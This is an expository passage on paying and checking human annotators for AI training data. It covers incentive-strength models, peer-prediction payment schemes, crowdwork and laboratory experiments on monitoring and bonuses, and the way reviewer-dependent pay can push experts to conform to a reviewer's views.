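In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues compared volunteers with workers on several pay schemes, using a difficult astronomy labelling task. They found that requesters could use financial incentives to trade quality for speed. The best form of pay therefore depends on the project.

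### How strongly to reward measured quality

The standard model of incentive strength treats the annotator's output as a single quantity that the company measures with error. If she makes effort *e*, the company observes *e* plus random noise with variance σ². The burden of that effort to her is *ke*²/2, where *k* determines how quickly the burden grows with effort. She receives a fixed sum plus a share *α* of measured output. This share is the incentive strength, as in the earlier models, although many textbooks write it as *β*.

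An extra unit of effort earns her *α* and costs her *ke*, so she stops at *e* = *α*/*k*. The company has to set the fixed sum high enough for her to accept the job, which means that it ends up paying for both her effort and the risk she bears. That risk costs ½*rα*²σ², where *r* is again her dislike of risk. Leaving aside what she could earn elsewhere, the company's gain is

*e* − *ke*²/2 − ½*rα*²σ² = *α*/*k* − *α*²/(2*k*) − ½*rα*²σ².

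Raising *α* slightly adds value at the rate (1 − *α*)/*k*, because she works harder, and adds cost at the rate *rα*σ², because her pay becomes riskier. The best share is where the two are equal:

*α* = 1/(1 + *rk*σ²).

With *k* = 1 and *r* = 2, the best share is 0.83 if σ² is 0.1, and 0.2 if σ² is 2. Since *k* is 1, her effort equals the share, while the ideal effort is 1. The company gains 0.42 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. It would gain 0.50 if it could see her effort.

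Suppose the first case is an internal pool whose work the company measures well, and the second is a distant pool whose work it measures badly. If the company offered the distant pool the same 0.83 share, those annotators would work as hard as the internal ones. But it would have to pay each of them 1.39 to accept the risk, and it would lose 0.90 overall. A requester that responds to disappointing work from a distant pool with a much larger bonus may end up worse off. According to the formula, it should reward the noisy measure weakly and accept less effort, unless it can improve the measure. The multitask problem is another reason for caution, because the model includes only one kind of effort and so can't show a bonus drawing effort away from other parts of the work.

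Distance matters here only because it affects how accurately a company can measure the work. A company that averages 20 independent checks of equal quality reduces the variance of its measurement error from 2 to 0.1, and can then offer the distant pool the same strong incentive as the internal one. An employee's work may be harder to measure than a contractor's if her manager relies on occasional impressions while the contractor's labels are regularly audited. The pools may still differ in how much they dislike risk. A contractor who needs this week's fees for rent probably minds an unlucky rejection more than a salaried employee minds a smaller bonus.

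### Proportional pay and pass marks

A company that has checked some of an annotator's items can pay her in proportion to her score, or pay a fixed bonus if she reaches a pass mark. Liu and colleagues compared these two contracts, again measuring attention by *η*, the share of items the annotator attends to. For each contract, they calculated the shortfall, or how much less the company gains than it would if it could see *η* directly.

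If the company makes *n* checks, and each carries an amount of information *I* about her attention, the shortfall shrinks like 1/(*In*) under proportional pay and like 1/√(*In* log *n*) under a pass-or-fail bonus. A company making 100 checks would need 1,000 to cut the shortfall to a tenth under proportional pay, and about 5,400 under a pass-or-fail bonus. Liu and colleagues also prove that no contract shrinks the shortfall at a faster rate than proportional pay. These results describe how quickly each contract improves as checks accumulate, so they do not rule out a pass-or-fail bonus doing well when there are few checks.

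The difference comes from how an annotator responds to a pass mark. With proportional pay, a little more attention raises her expected pay by the same amount however well she is already doing. More checks make her average score less variable, so the company has to compensate her for less risk. With a pass mark, extra attention helps only if it raises her chance of passing, so she eases off until she is just above the mark, as she would with gold questions. More checks let her aim closer to the mark, so she still has a small chance of failing through bad luck, and the company has to pay her for accepting it. Liu, Cai and colleagues found the same slow rate for a broader class of pass-or-fail tests, including tests based on gold questions.

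The information in each check is

*I* = *c*²/(1 − *c*²*η*²),

where *c* is again how informative the check is. For an annotator who attends to 90% of items, a check with *c* = 0.9 carries 0.81/0.344, or about 2.36 units. A check with *c* = 0.3 carries 0.09/0.927, or about 0.097. The better check is worth about 24 of the weaker ones, so under proportional pay, 100 clear items could do the work of roughly 2,400 debatable ones.

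The model makes two important assumptions, that annotators dislike risk and that they can choose any level of attention. If they did not dislike risk, even a single check could support an ideal contract, provided that the payment could vary enough. If they could choose only among a few levels of attention, earlier work by Frick and others shows that a pass-or-fail bonus would approach the best result possible with those levels exponentially fast. Liu and colleagues consider a continuous choice more realistic for annotation. That is probably right for someone who reads a little less carefully towards the end of a shift, but the decision to paste every item into a chatbot is closer to all or nothing, and a pass-or-fail bonus may deal with it well.

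### What experiments on paid online work found

Some evidence suggests that higher pay leads people to do more work but not better work. In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported two experiments on Mechanical Turk. In the first, workers sorted traffic-camera pictures into chronological order for between nothing and 10 cents a set. Workers on higher rates sorted more sets but were no more accurate. They also thought the work was worth more, so they may not have felt better rewarded. The Penn Gazette reported that Watts later presented experimental results in a lecture to challenge the idea that higher pay improves performance.

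The form of payment did matter. In the second experiment, workers searched for words in puzzles, and paying them per completed puzzle produced better work for less money than paying them per word.

Later experiments found that money can also improve quality. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article containing 20 inserted spelling mistakes. They offered everyone 50 cents. Some workers could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, some received the extra dollar unconditionally, and the rest had no bonus. Workers with the quality bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those without a bonus. The unconditional dollar had the same effect, but total pay was $1.50 per worker, compared with an average of $0.97 with the quality bonus.

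The reason an unconditional payment improved the work is less obvious. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers expect requesters to reject poor work, so they see ordinary pay as partly dependent on quality, and a larger payment gives them more to lose. To test this, the researchers promised to pay some workers even if they found only one mistake. Among workers without a bonus, those given this promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it, which is good evidence that fear of rejection makes people more careful.

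It cannot be the whole explanation, because the published differences imply that the unconditional dollar raised the number of mistakes found by about 1.5 even among workers with guaranteed payment. Goodwill towards a generous requester might account for this. In a later experiment, Ho and colleagues found that a surprise bonus worked no better than the same amount announced in advance. That rules out pleasant surprise as the cause, but not goodwill, since people may also work harder for a requester they already know pays well.

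That later experiment used 20 pairs of pictures, half of them identical and half with small differences. The researchers assigned 200 workers to each of four pay schemes. Workers did best when they earned 50 cents plus $1 for judging at least 80% of the pairs correctly. They did better than workers who received a flat $1.50, even though the bonus scheme paid at most $1.50.

Bonus size and the clarity of the standard also affected the proofreading. A bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect. Across the amounts tested, workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar, although the gains shrank as the bonus grew. Requiring workers to find 25% or 75% of the mistakes others had found seemed to help, but requiring them to find all of those mistakes did not clearly improve the results, perhaps because some workers gave up.

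Workers who had to find five mistakes found 1.9 fewer than those who had to find 25% of what others found, although 25% of 20 mistakes is also five. This comparison fits the theory of pass marks particularly well, because workers who knew exactly how many mistakes they needed had less reason to continue. But they did not stop reading any earlier in the article, so they may have read less closely.

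*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 incentive schemes and found that most made little difference to accuracy. This may be partly because the bonuses were small. Ho and colleagues point out that the bonuses for quality were only 3 cents on top of a 30-cent payment.

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *What Motivates Effort?*, ran a much larger experiment with a task that needed no skill. They had 9,861 Mechanical Turk workers press two keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair of presses. They paid every worker $1 and randomly assigned each to one of 18 treatments, some of which are shown below.

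| Extra pay | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1,521 |
| Surprise 40 cents, whatever the score | 1,602 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 |
| 1% chance of $1 per 100 points | 1,896 |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 |
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 |
| 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 |

Most of the benefit came from the first small payment. Paying 1 cent per 100 points cost about 20 cents per worker and raised the score by a third. Raising the rate tenfold cost almost $2 more per worker and added only 7%. People can press keys only so fast, and annotators may similarly have little more effort to give once they are offered a moderate bonus.

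Workers offered a 1% chance of $1 scored about 7% lower than workers offered a certain cent, although the two are worth the same on average. Checking only a few items and attaching a large reward to each therefore reduces the checking a requester has to do, but it may motivate people less than small, regular payments with the same average value.

DellaVigna and Pope also offered some workers a fixed bonus for reaching 2,000 points. Many finished at exactly 2,000 or slightly above, and unusually few finished just below, so the bonus led people to aim for that score. The software counted every key press accurately, so the experiment is a good test of whether people respond to incentives, but it doesn't show whether a bonus makes them careful about anything the requester cannot see.

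### When effort can improve a label

Ho and colleagues also tested quality bonuses on two tasks where the bonuses made no clear difference. In one, 220 workers copied out handwritten text. Those without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, which left little room to improve. Even on the harder of the two images, accuracy was 93.5% with the bonus and 92.3% without it, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

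In the other task, 400 workers transcribed short recordings of people with heavy accents. Accuracy without a bonus was only 75.4%, which left plenty of room to improve, but none of the three bonus schemes raised it. Most workers probably could not have understood more by listening again.

A quality bonus can help only on tasks where trying harder produces a better answer. Ho and colleagues call these tasks effort-responsive and recommend a simple pilot to identify them. The requester gives the task to a few people on fixed pay and compares how long they take with how well they do. In proofreading, people who spent longer found 0.42 more mistakes per extra minute, and in the picture task they gave 0.17 more correct answers per extra minute. Time spent was not significantly related to performance in the handwriting or transcription tasks.

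The pilot can mislead because workers who take longer may also differ from faster workers in other ways. If the most able workers are also the fastest, time and quality may appear unrelated even though each worker would do better by slowing down. Offering a bonus to a random half of the workers in the pilot is a more direct test, though it costs more.

Labelling projects often mix these cases. Finding a contradiction deep in a long answer is like proofreading, so more careful reading will probably help. A generalist who has to judge a claim about drug interactions is more like the transcriber who cannot make out the accent. The requester needs to give her a source to consult or use a different annotator.

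Sometimes annotators may have no settled opinion to report, however hard they try. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer questions about values without holding a real view, or form one on the spot from details of the question. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority's judgement about harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Some of that inconsistency may have been carelessness, which pay could reduce. But a bonus for consistency would also encourage annotators without a view to invent a rule and stick to it, which would make their labels look more reliable than they are.

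### Paying by comparison with other annotators

A quality bonus needs a measure of quality, and many comparisons have no answer key. One alternative is to pay an annotator according to how her labels relate to other people's. Economists and computer scientists call this peer prediction.

A simple scheme pays workers for agreeing with each other. Bohren and Kravitz (2013), in *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable*, give the example of an auction website that hires people to check pictures for obscene content. Five percent of the pictures are obscene. Looking at a picture takes effort worth 2 cents to the worker and always shows whether it is obscene. The website never learns the right answer, so it has a second worker check the same picture and pays both only if they agree.

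A worker who marks a picture acceptable without looking will match a careful colleague 95% of the time. Looking therefore raises her chance of getting paid by only five percentage points, so the fee has to be 40 cents to justify 2 cents of effort. With two workers, each picture costs the website 80 cents.

The website can reduce this cost by grouping pictures into batches of ten and paying only if the two workers agree on all ten. A worker who never looks at the pictures now has only a 60% chance of getting paid, so a fee of about 50 cents for the whole batch is enough. The cost falls to just under 10 cents per picture.

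Batches increase the risk to honest workers if a careful look at a picture does not always reveal the right answer. If two careful people agreed on 97% of pictures, they would disagree on at least one picture in about a quarter of batches and lose all their pay for those batches. Bohren and Kravitz also consider a cheaper contract that pays a worker only if somebody checks her work and confirms it. They call this implausible because the website could avoid paying her by never checking.

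A more basic weakness of paying for agreement is that workers can agree without looking at the pictures. If they all mark every picture acceptable, they all collect the full fee. Nobody gains by deviating, since a worker who reported an obscene picture would disagree with her colleague and lose her pay. This is called an uninformative equilibrium, a stable pattern of behaviour in which the labels contain no information. Workers even prefer it to labelling carefully, because they receive the same pay for no effort.

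In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a remedy that compares how often workers agree on the same item with how often they agree on different items. Suppose two workers each earn a bonus if they give the same label to a shared picture, and each loses the same amount if her label for one picture matches the other's label for an unrelated one. If both mark everything acceptable without looking, the bonus and penalty cancel out. If both look, they always agree on the shared picture, but their labels for unrelated pictures match 90.5% of the time. Looking is therefore worth 9.5% of the bonus on average, so a bonus of about 21 cents would justify 2 cents of effort. If half the pictures were obscene, a bonus of 4 cents would be enough.

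In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) adapted this idea to comparisons like those that developers use to train reward models. Suppose one annotator compares answers A and B, while two others each compare one of these answers with a third answer, C. If the first annotator chooses A, she earns a bonus when one colleague prefers A to C and pays an equal penalty when the other prefers B to C. If 80% of people prefer A to C but only 50% prefer B to C, then on average choosing A earns her 30% of the bonus, choosing B loses her the same amount, and choosing at random earns her nothing.

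The scheme assumes that if people generally prefer A to B, A will also do better than B against other answers. Chen and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, honest reporting is an equilibrium and pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, 2025) also models annotators who choose how hard to work and whether to report honestly. It uses the same assumptions about preferences that developers make when they train reward models. Manyika and colleagues set three requirements for a good payment rule. Two concern honest reporting and effort, and the third, Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, addresses the problem of annotators settling on uninformative answers. Their proposed mechanism, Acyclic Peer Agreement, is so far a theoretical suggestion, and they said they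 hoped to prove that it met all three requirements.

Some evidence suggests that thinking about other people's answers improves accuracy in practice. In the experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen, workers were most accurate when their pay depended on how well they anticipated their colleagues' answers. Ho and colleagues note that penalising disagreement with others also improved accuracy in that experiment, while the other three performance-based payments did not. These results do not confirm the theory behind peer prediction, because workers may have responded to the prospect of being compared with others rather than working out their best strategy.

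The proofs also rely on assumptions that may fail in a labelling project. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models and identifies the main practical barrier as the assumption that everyone starts with the same expectations. It shows that a large and diverse enough pool can make up for differences in those expectations. Most guarantees also concern average payments, and *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) examines how they can fail when pay is not proportional to the score, as with a pass-or-fail bonus. It also warns that rewarding effort may disadvantage people who have little time or are unfamiliar with the task.

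These payments, like agreement scores, fail when annotators share a shortcut. Annotators who all choose the longer answer, or all consult the same chatbot, will agree on the same item much more often than on unrelated ones, so they will earn the reward meant for careful readers. Honest reading may also be an equilibrium, but it takes more work. A requester that pays annotators by comparing their answers therefore still needs some gold questions.

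## When checking and bonuses reduce care

Frey (1993), in *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?*, argued that closer checking can make people less careful. Some people work harder than they have to because they feel they have an unwritten understanding with their employer. If the employer starts to watch them closely, they take it as a sign of distrust and withdraw the extra effort. Economists call this fall in willing effort crowding out. The models of checking and pay exclude this effect because in them annotators make an effort only when they gain by it, so a closer check may waste money but can't make anyone less careful.

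Frey expected crowding out to outweigh the ordinary disciplining effect where the two sides have a personal relationship, and the opposite in impersonal dealings, such as those in a competitive market. The same audit could therefore make annotators who are distant from the requester more careful and those who are close to the requester less careful.

A check could increase care in an external pool and reduce it in an internal one, even if each type of annotator reacts the same way in both. Suppose, with invented figures, that conscientious annotators read 95% of items properly and skimmers read 50%. The requester pays for a new check, which worries the skimmers and annoys the conscientious annotators, so that both groups now read 90% properly. If half of an external pool is conscientious, the share of items read properly rises from 72.5% to 90%. If nine-tenths of an internal pool is conscientious,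 the share falls from 90.5% to 90%.

### Audits among strangers and acquaintances

Surveys of managers provided early support for Frey's argument. Managers who were monitored more closely worked shorter hours when they answered to a chief executive, but longer hours when a parent company supervised them impersonally. Hours are a poor measure of effort, so *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?* (Dickinson and Villeval, 2004) used an experiment with 182 students in Lyon instead.

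Half the students played employers and half played workers, who had one minute per round to climb a hidden hill on a screen by clicking. Ordinary steps were free but too slow to reach the target height of 75. Reaching it with fast steps cost about 20 points on average. The employer chose the chance of an audit, from 0 to 100%. A worker earned 100 points unless an audit caught her below the target, in which case she earned 60, or only 20 if she had not reached a height of 40, which anyone could do for free. Being caught after reaching 40 but not the target therefore lost her 40 points, so a purely selfish worker would spend the 20 points only if the chance of an audit was at least 50%.

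Everyone played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners and ten with a single partner, whom they met beforehand for a five-minute chat about hobbies and favourite music. The employer profited from the worker's output in some sessions and received a fixed fee in others.

Most workers climbed higher when audits were more likely. Where the employer profited from output, strangers climbed about 1.1 units higher for each extra ten percentage points in the chance of an audit, while acquaintances showed no change. With no audits, acquaintances climbed about 4.3 units higher than strangers, so by this estimate their advantage disappears once the chance of an audit reaches about 40%. Where the employer received a fixed fee, audits showed no sign of crowding out effort. Workers may have resented audits only when the employer stood to gain from them.

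Closer audits thus stopped helping in personal relationships, but on average they did little harm. In the published 2008 version of their study, Dickinson and Villeval conclude that most workers responded to discipline and that crowding out appeared only above a certain level of monitoring.

Even this may overstate the effect. Employers chose the audit rates, and they audited more after poor work. When an employer and worker stayed paired, that alone would link frequent audits to low output, because lazy workers would be audited more. The estimate for no audits is also unreliable, since employers chose not to audit in only 53 of 1,820 rounds.

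### Minimum requirements and distrust

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) used a simpler game. A worker has 120 points and decides how many to give to the employer, who receives two points for each one given. Before the worker decides, the employer can either leave the worker free or require a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points in different versions. Most workers gave less when the employer imposed a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw it as a sign of distrust. Employers who left workers free earned significantly more in the versions with minimums of 5 and 10. The difference was not significant with a minimum of 20, probably because that minimum made selfish workers give more.

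Later experiments have largely confirmed that many people give less under control, but not that control generally leaves the employer worse off. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2012 repetition of the study by Ziegelmeyer and others as mixed for this reason.

To test whether distance matters, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020, *Reactions to (the absence of) control and workplace arrangements*) had 208 students play a similar game in a laboratory and 232 play it online from wherever they liked. Workers chose an effort level from 1 to 10, and employers could set a minimum of 2 or 3.

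| Average effort | No minimum | Minimum of 2 | Minimum of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 3.46 | 3.51 | 3.63 |
| Online | 2.79 | 3.15 | 3.60 |

These results support a mild version of Frey's prediction. Without control, online workers put in about a fifth less effort than laboratory workers, and the higher minimum almost closed the gap. This is partly because a minimum of 3 raises the effort of anyone who would have chosen 1. But fewer online workers also objected to control, with 17% reducing their effort under it in most rounds, compared with 28% in the laboratory. Control did not backfire on average in either setting, and employers earned the most with the highest minimum in both.

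Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer also describe an experiment by Burdin and others that helps explain the reaction. Uncontrolled workers gave less when a neutral third party, rather than the employer, had decided whether to impose a minimum, while controlled workers gave about the same either way. People therefore seem to reward an employer for trusting them more than they punish one for controlling them. If so, a requester who adds a check loses some goodwill but need not fear sabotage.

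Who imposes the rule may also matter. In *Control Aversion in Hierarchies* (De Chiara, Engl and colleagues, 2022), 197 participants played a version of the game with a chief executive, supervisors and workers. Workers gave 29.8 of their 120 points when nobody controlled them, 24.3 when the chief executive imposed a minimum of 5 on everyone, and 22.4 when their own supervisor imposed it. A general rule may feel less like a judgement of the individual. However, supervisors gained twice as much as the chief executive from each point, which may also have affected how workers reacted.

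### Crowdworkers who lost the freedom to skip

An experiment on Mechanical Turk comes closer to labelling and fits Frey's theory less well. In two rounds, in 2018 and 2020, researchers paid 693 workers $1 each to extract information from 20 pictures of lacrosse matches. Workers could skip a picture by marking it unreadable, and they knew the researchers would accept and pay for all their work. They all then did a second set of 20. Half worked on the same terms, while the others learned they would lose their pay if they marked more than eight pictures unreadable.

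The researchers deliberately chose a rule that workers could easily evade by typing in nonsense. Workers under the rule skipped fewer pictures but made about 17% more errors than they otherwise would have, and they got 5.5% fewer pictures right. Replacing skipped pictures with careless guesses would not have changed the number they got right, so the drop suggests that they also tried less.

The loss came from the better workers, those who had spent the most time on the first set. Their number of correct pictures fell by 8.7% overall and by 20.5% on the hardest third. The other workers showed no significant change.

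These workers had no personal relationship with the requester, so on Frey's account the check should have increased their effort or, because it was so weak, had no effect. It seems that a distant pool can also include people whose goodwill a check can reduce. But these workers had all just completed a set without being checked, and the new rule may have offended them because it was a change. People who are checked from their first day may not mind.

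### Small payments

Bonuses can also reduce effort. For *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini paid students a flat fee to take a 50-question test. Students offered no further payment answered about 28 questions correctly. Those offered a tenth of a shekel (a few US cents) per correct answer got about 23 right, and those offered one shekel or more got about 34. The tiny payment seems to have made students treat the test as badly paid work rather than a favour.

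This result has not appeared in paid online work. Even the smallest payments raised scores in DellaVigna and Pope's key-pressing experiment, and the 5-cent bonus that Ho and colleagues offered proofreaders did no visible harm. Crowdworkers come to the platform for money, so a small bonus is unlikely to change how they see the task. The risk is probably greater with volunteers or with employees who already help willingly.

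Some kinds of crowding out may also not occur in labelling because the work is too dull. Dickinson and Villeval cite the psychologist Edward Deci and others, who argued that rewards cannot undermine a person's interest in an activity she already finds boring. But an annotator may still care about the purpose of the work or the people she does it for.

### Telling annotators what the labels are for

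*Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2012) tested whether the purpose of a task matters to anonymous workers. The researchers hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk to mark cells in medical images. Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes. The first image paid 10 cents, the second 9 cents and so on down to 2 cents, and workers could stop after any image. They did not know they were in an experiment.

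One group learned that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers, who thanked them. Another group marked "objects of interest" with no explanation. A third group also received no explanation and read a warning that the researchers would not keep their labels.

| | Tumour cells | No explanation | Labels discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation: completed at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
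| Quantity: labelled five or more images | About 23% more likely | Baseline | No clear change |
| Quality: share of cells found | No clear change | Baseline | About 7% lower |

People who were told the task had a good purpose were more likely to take it and worked longer, but they were not more accurate. Accuracy had limited room to improve, because workers found 91% of the cells on average. Those told the purpose also accepted lower pay, earning $1.34 an hour, 6 cents less than those who received no explanation.

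The group whose labels were to be discarded is the most interesting for the theory of deterrence, because these workers had no reason to fear a check. Random clicks would apparently have earned them the same money, yet they found only about 7% fewer cells. Some may not have believed that their labels would be discarded, and those who most disliked pointless work may have left before starting. Still, most of their care does not seem to have depended on anyone looking at the result.

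Like Katya, workers at many vendors are in much the same position as the group that was given no explanation. A requester who tells annotators what the labels are for can expect to recruit and keep more of them, but can't count on them to read more closely. Knowing the purpose may also put some people off. A journalist, for example, may not want to train a model that could replace her.

Annotators should not get the impression that nobody will use their work. A developer that expects to discard much of the early batches can truthfully tell annotators that these labels help find faults in the instructions. That gives them a better reason to take care than being told the batch is only practice.

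### Distance without loss of contact

Physical distance alone need not reduce effort. In *Does Working from Home Work?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2015) studied call-centre staff at Ctrip, a Chinese travel agency. The company randomly chose about half of the eligible volunteers to work from home four days a week for nine months, while the rest stayed in the office. Both groups kept the same team leaders and pay scheme, and computers logged their calls.

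The home workers' performance rose by 13%, mostly because they took fewer breaks and sick days and so spent more time on the phone. The rest of the gain came from handling more calls per minute. The quality of their calls did not fall.

Ctrip's employees worked from home but still belonged to the organisation, with a permanent employer, a familiar manager and a weekly day in the office. The company could also count nearly everything they did. An external annotator's work may be counted too, but the annotator may have none of those ties. The home workers were also volunteers, who probably expected to work well at home. The type of task may matter too. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer cite a 2012 experiment by Dutcher in which people working outside the laboratory were more productive at creative tasks but less productive at dull ones. Dutcher's result is a reason for concern about remote work on repetitive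 labelling, but less so for writing difficult prompts.

### Choosing checks for each pool

None of these experiments involved people comparing chatbot replies for months. In most of the student games, effort is a number that the employer can see, so nobody can appear careful while skimming. The games are therefore better evidence of how people feel about control than of how much hidden care they would withdraw. The two Mechanical Turk studies used real labelling tasks, but short ones with clear answers. No published experiment, even from 2025 or 2026, seems to have randomly varied checks in both an internal and an external pool of annotators.

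The evidence still supports checking work rather than simply trusting people. Most workers in Dickinson and Villeval's experiment responded to audits, as did many of the call-centre staff whom Nagin and colleagues studied. An external pool paid per item needs checks that are hard to evade, such as disguised gold questions and random audits. A cap on how often annotators may answer "unclear" is a poor choice because it resembles the rule in the lacrosse experiment. It deters few skimmers and pushes honest people to guess.

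In an internal pool, the requester can usually learn more by discussing disputed items with annotators than by recording their screens. The requester can still use self-consistency checks, preferably on everyone, including the researchers. It can also explain to annotators that these checks reveal unclear instructions as well. De Chiara and colleagues cite experiments in which people minded control less when they thought it was legitimate, for example because it prevented theft. Annotators who know that earlier contractors submitted chatbot text have a reason to accept a check that would otherwise seem insulting.

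For both internal and external annotators, it is probably better to introduce checks at the start and apply them to everyone. If a team leader starts auditing one annotator after trusting her for six months, the annotator will reasonably conclude that the leader suspects her of something.

### Signs that a check is backfiring

A check can appear to work even when it backfires. In the lacrosse experiment, workers skipped fewer pictures, so a manager who tracked only that number would have seen an improvement. But they made more errors, mostly on hard pictures and among people who had previously taken the most trouble. The rule also narrowed the range of performance, with fewer very bad and very good workers.

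A requester should therefore look at what the new check does not measure. Care may be falling if "unclear" flags become rare while experts find more mistakes on difficult items, or if the best annotators start working at the same speed as everyone else. Fewer questions and comments from annotators may be another sign, although they may also mean the instructions have improved.

The most reliable test is to introduce the check for a random half of the annotators and have experts audit difficult items from both halves, without knowing which half each item came from. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, the experts would need to audit about 680 items from each half, and more if each annotator contributes many of them. A large external pool can supply that many. With an internal pool as small as IBM's seven people, the researchers would learn more by asking the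 annotators what they think of the check.

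## Reviewing labels that only an expert can judge

Audits, gold questions and entry tests all rely on someone who knows the right answer. In expert-dependent annotation, only a specialist can produce the label or tell whether it is right. For example, when a cardiologist labels a chatbot's advice about drug interactions, only another specialist can check the label. A qualified checker costs about as much per hour as the annotator, and the requester cannot see how carefully the checker reads either.

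### The regress of reviewers

Liu and colleagues noted that a company relying on expert audits still needs a way to assess the experts. If it puts a senior reviewer above them, it needs a way to assess that reviewer too. A complete set of known answers would solve this problem, but Harvey and colleagues observe that nobody would need to annotate items whose answers were already available.

Expert review is also slow. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared unlabelled work by people and models, and each comparison took over an hour on average. For every model, three experts graded each of three attempts at 220 tasks, which comes to roughly 2,000 hours. Rechecking a tenth of those comparisons would take about 200 more hours.

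The project started with no reviewers, so OpenAI's researchers began by reading every task that experts had written. They picked the experts who consistently wrote good tasks and trained them as reviewers. The best reviewers became lead reviewers, who found and mentored others. The researchers kept checking tasks that reviewers had approved.

This chain still ended with researchers who presumably had no experience of most of the 44 occupations. They could tell whether a task was clear and complete, but they had to trust, for example, one nurse's opinion of another nurse's clinical judgement. The project limited this problem by having a generalist check only that a task met the project's requirements, and then having someone from the same occupation judge whether it was realistic. The problem is more serious when a generalist's verdict decides a specialist's pay.

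### Why a careful expert may give the wrong answer

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that paying people according to a supervisor's opinion gives them a reason to repeat that opinion. In the model, as explained in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men*, an employer wants to know some quantity. The harder a worker studies it, the more accurate her estimate becomes. Her supervisor has a rougher estimate of his own. If nobody will ever learn the true figure, the employer can only base her pay on how close her estimate is to her supervisor's.

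This gives her a reason to work. Both estimates scatter around the truth, so a more accurate estimate will on average be closer to the supervisor's. But if she can also learn something about what he thinks, she can earn more by moving her report towards his view.

In a simple version, her own estimate *S* has an error with variance *s*², and the supervisor's estimate has an error with variance *b*². She also has a hint *H* about his estimate, perhaps from his past decisions, and the hint has an error with variance *h*². If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and she knows nothing else, the report that will on average be closest to his estimate is

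*R* = (1 − *w*)*S* + *wH*, where *w* = (*s*² + *b*²)/(*s*² + *b*² + *h*²).

Suppose the annotator has to score a chatbot's answer out of 100. Her own reading suggests 40, and the hint suggests the reviewer will give 70. If *s*² is 100, *b*² is 400 and *h*² is 500, then *w* is one half and she reports 55. Her honest scores would typically be about 10 points from the truth, while the scores she submits are typically about 16 points away.

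In the formula, *b*² is larger when a generalist reviewer knows less, so the annotator puts more weight, *w*, on guessing his opinion. If the reviewer were as accurate as the annotator, *w* would fall from 50% to 29%.

Conformity also increases as *h*² falls, so annotators who know their reviewers well have more opportunity to please them. Annotators in IBM's and OpenAI's projects benefited from learning what the researchers thought, because the researchers defined what a good label was. But a researcher's opinion about cardiology does not determine whether a cardiology label is correct. An internal pool may therefore be more prone to conformity than an external one if both depend on the reviewer's approval.

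### When agreeing with the reviewer pays better

The same thing can happen with a simple choice. Suppose a pharmacist knows that answer A is right, but answer B repeats a common belief. She expects a generalist reviewer to choose B 70% of the time. She earns $20 for each label he accepts, so she can expect to earn an average of $6 by choosing A and $14 by choosing B.

If the reviewer chooses the wrong answer with probability *p* and the fee is *F*, conforming earns her (2*p* − 1)*F* more than honesty. She will conform unless giving an answer she knows to be wrong bothers her more than losing that amount. In this case the difference is $8. If $18 were guaranteed and only $2 depended on the review, the difference would be 80 cents, and many pharmacists would probably give the answer they believe is right.

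Stronger incentives can therefore make labels worse even when they make people work harder. Suppose the pharmacist labels 100 items. The reviewer knows the right answer for 80 of them, and for each of the other 20 always prefers a particular wrong answer. On fixed pay, she reads fairly quickly and reports what she thinks. When her pay depends on acceptance, she reads more carefully, but the closer reading also helps her recognise which items the reviewer will get wrong.

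| | Fixed pay | Pay per accepted label |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 80 ordinary items | 72 | 76 |
| Right on the 20 hard items | 14 | 2 |
| Right overall | 86 | 78 |
| Accepted by the reviewer | 78 | 94 |

Most of the new errors are on the items for which the company needed the pharmacist, and the reviewer could have got 80 items right without her. A manager who looked only at the acceptance rate would miss this and think the new scheme had succeeded.

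Prendergast concluded that firms may do better without incentive pay, because workers then have no reason to distort what they report. This distortion differs from the multitask problem because the annotator has done the work, but the bonus gives her a reason to hide what she found.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) disagreed in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*. They showed that optimally designed contracts, which they call integrity contracts, can secure both effort and honest reports, so the trade-off is not inevitable in theory. But designing such a contract presumably requires a good idea of how accurate each side is, which a project with hundreds of annotators and changing reviewers is unlikely to have.

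Overcoming Bias suggests a simpler precaution, which is for the supervisor to hide his opinion until the worker has reported. Real managers often make their views known instead, and the post suggests they do so because their own bosses judge them by whether their staff agree with them. Labelling projects can create the same pressure by scoring reviewers on how often lead reviewers agree with them. Prendergast and Topel (1993) also warn in *Favoritism in Organizations* that monitoring supervisors' decisions can create yes men, and they expect firms to respond by making pay depend less on performance.

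### How often qualified experts agree

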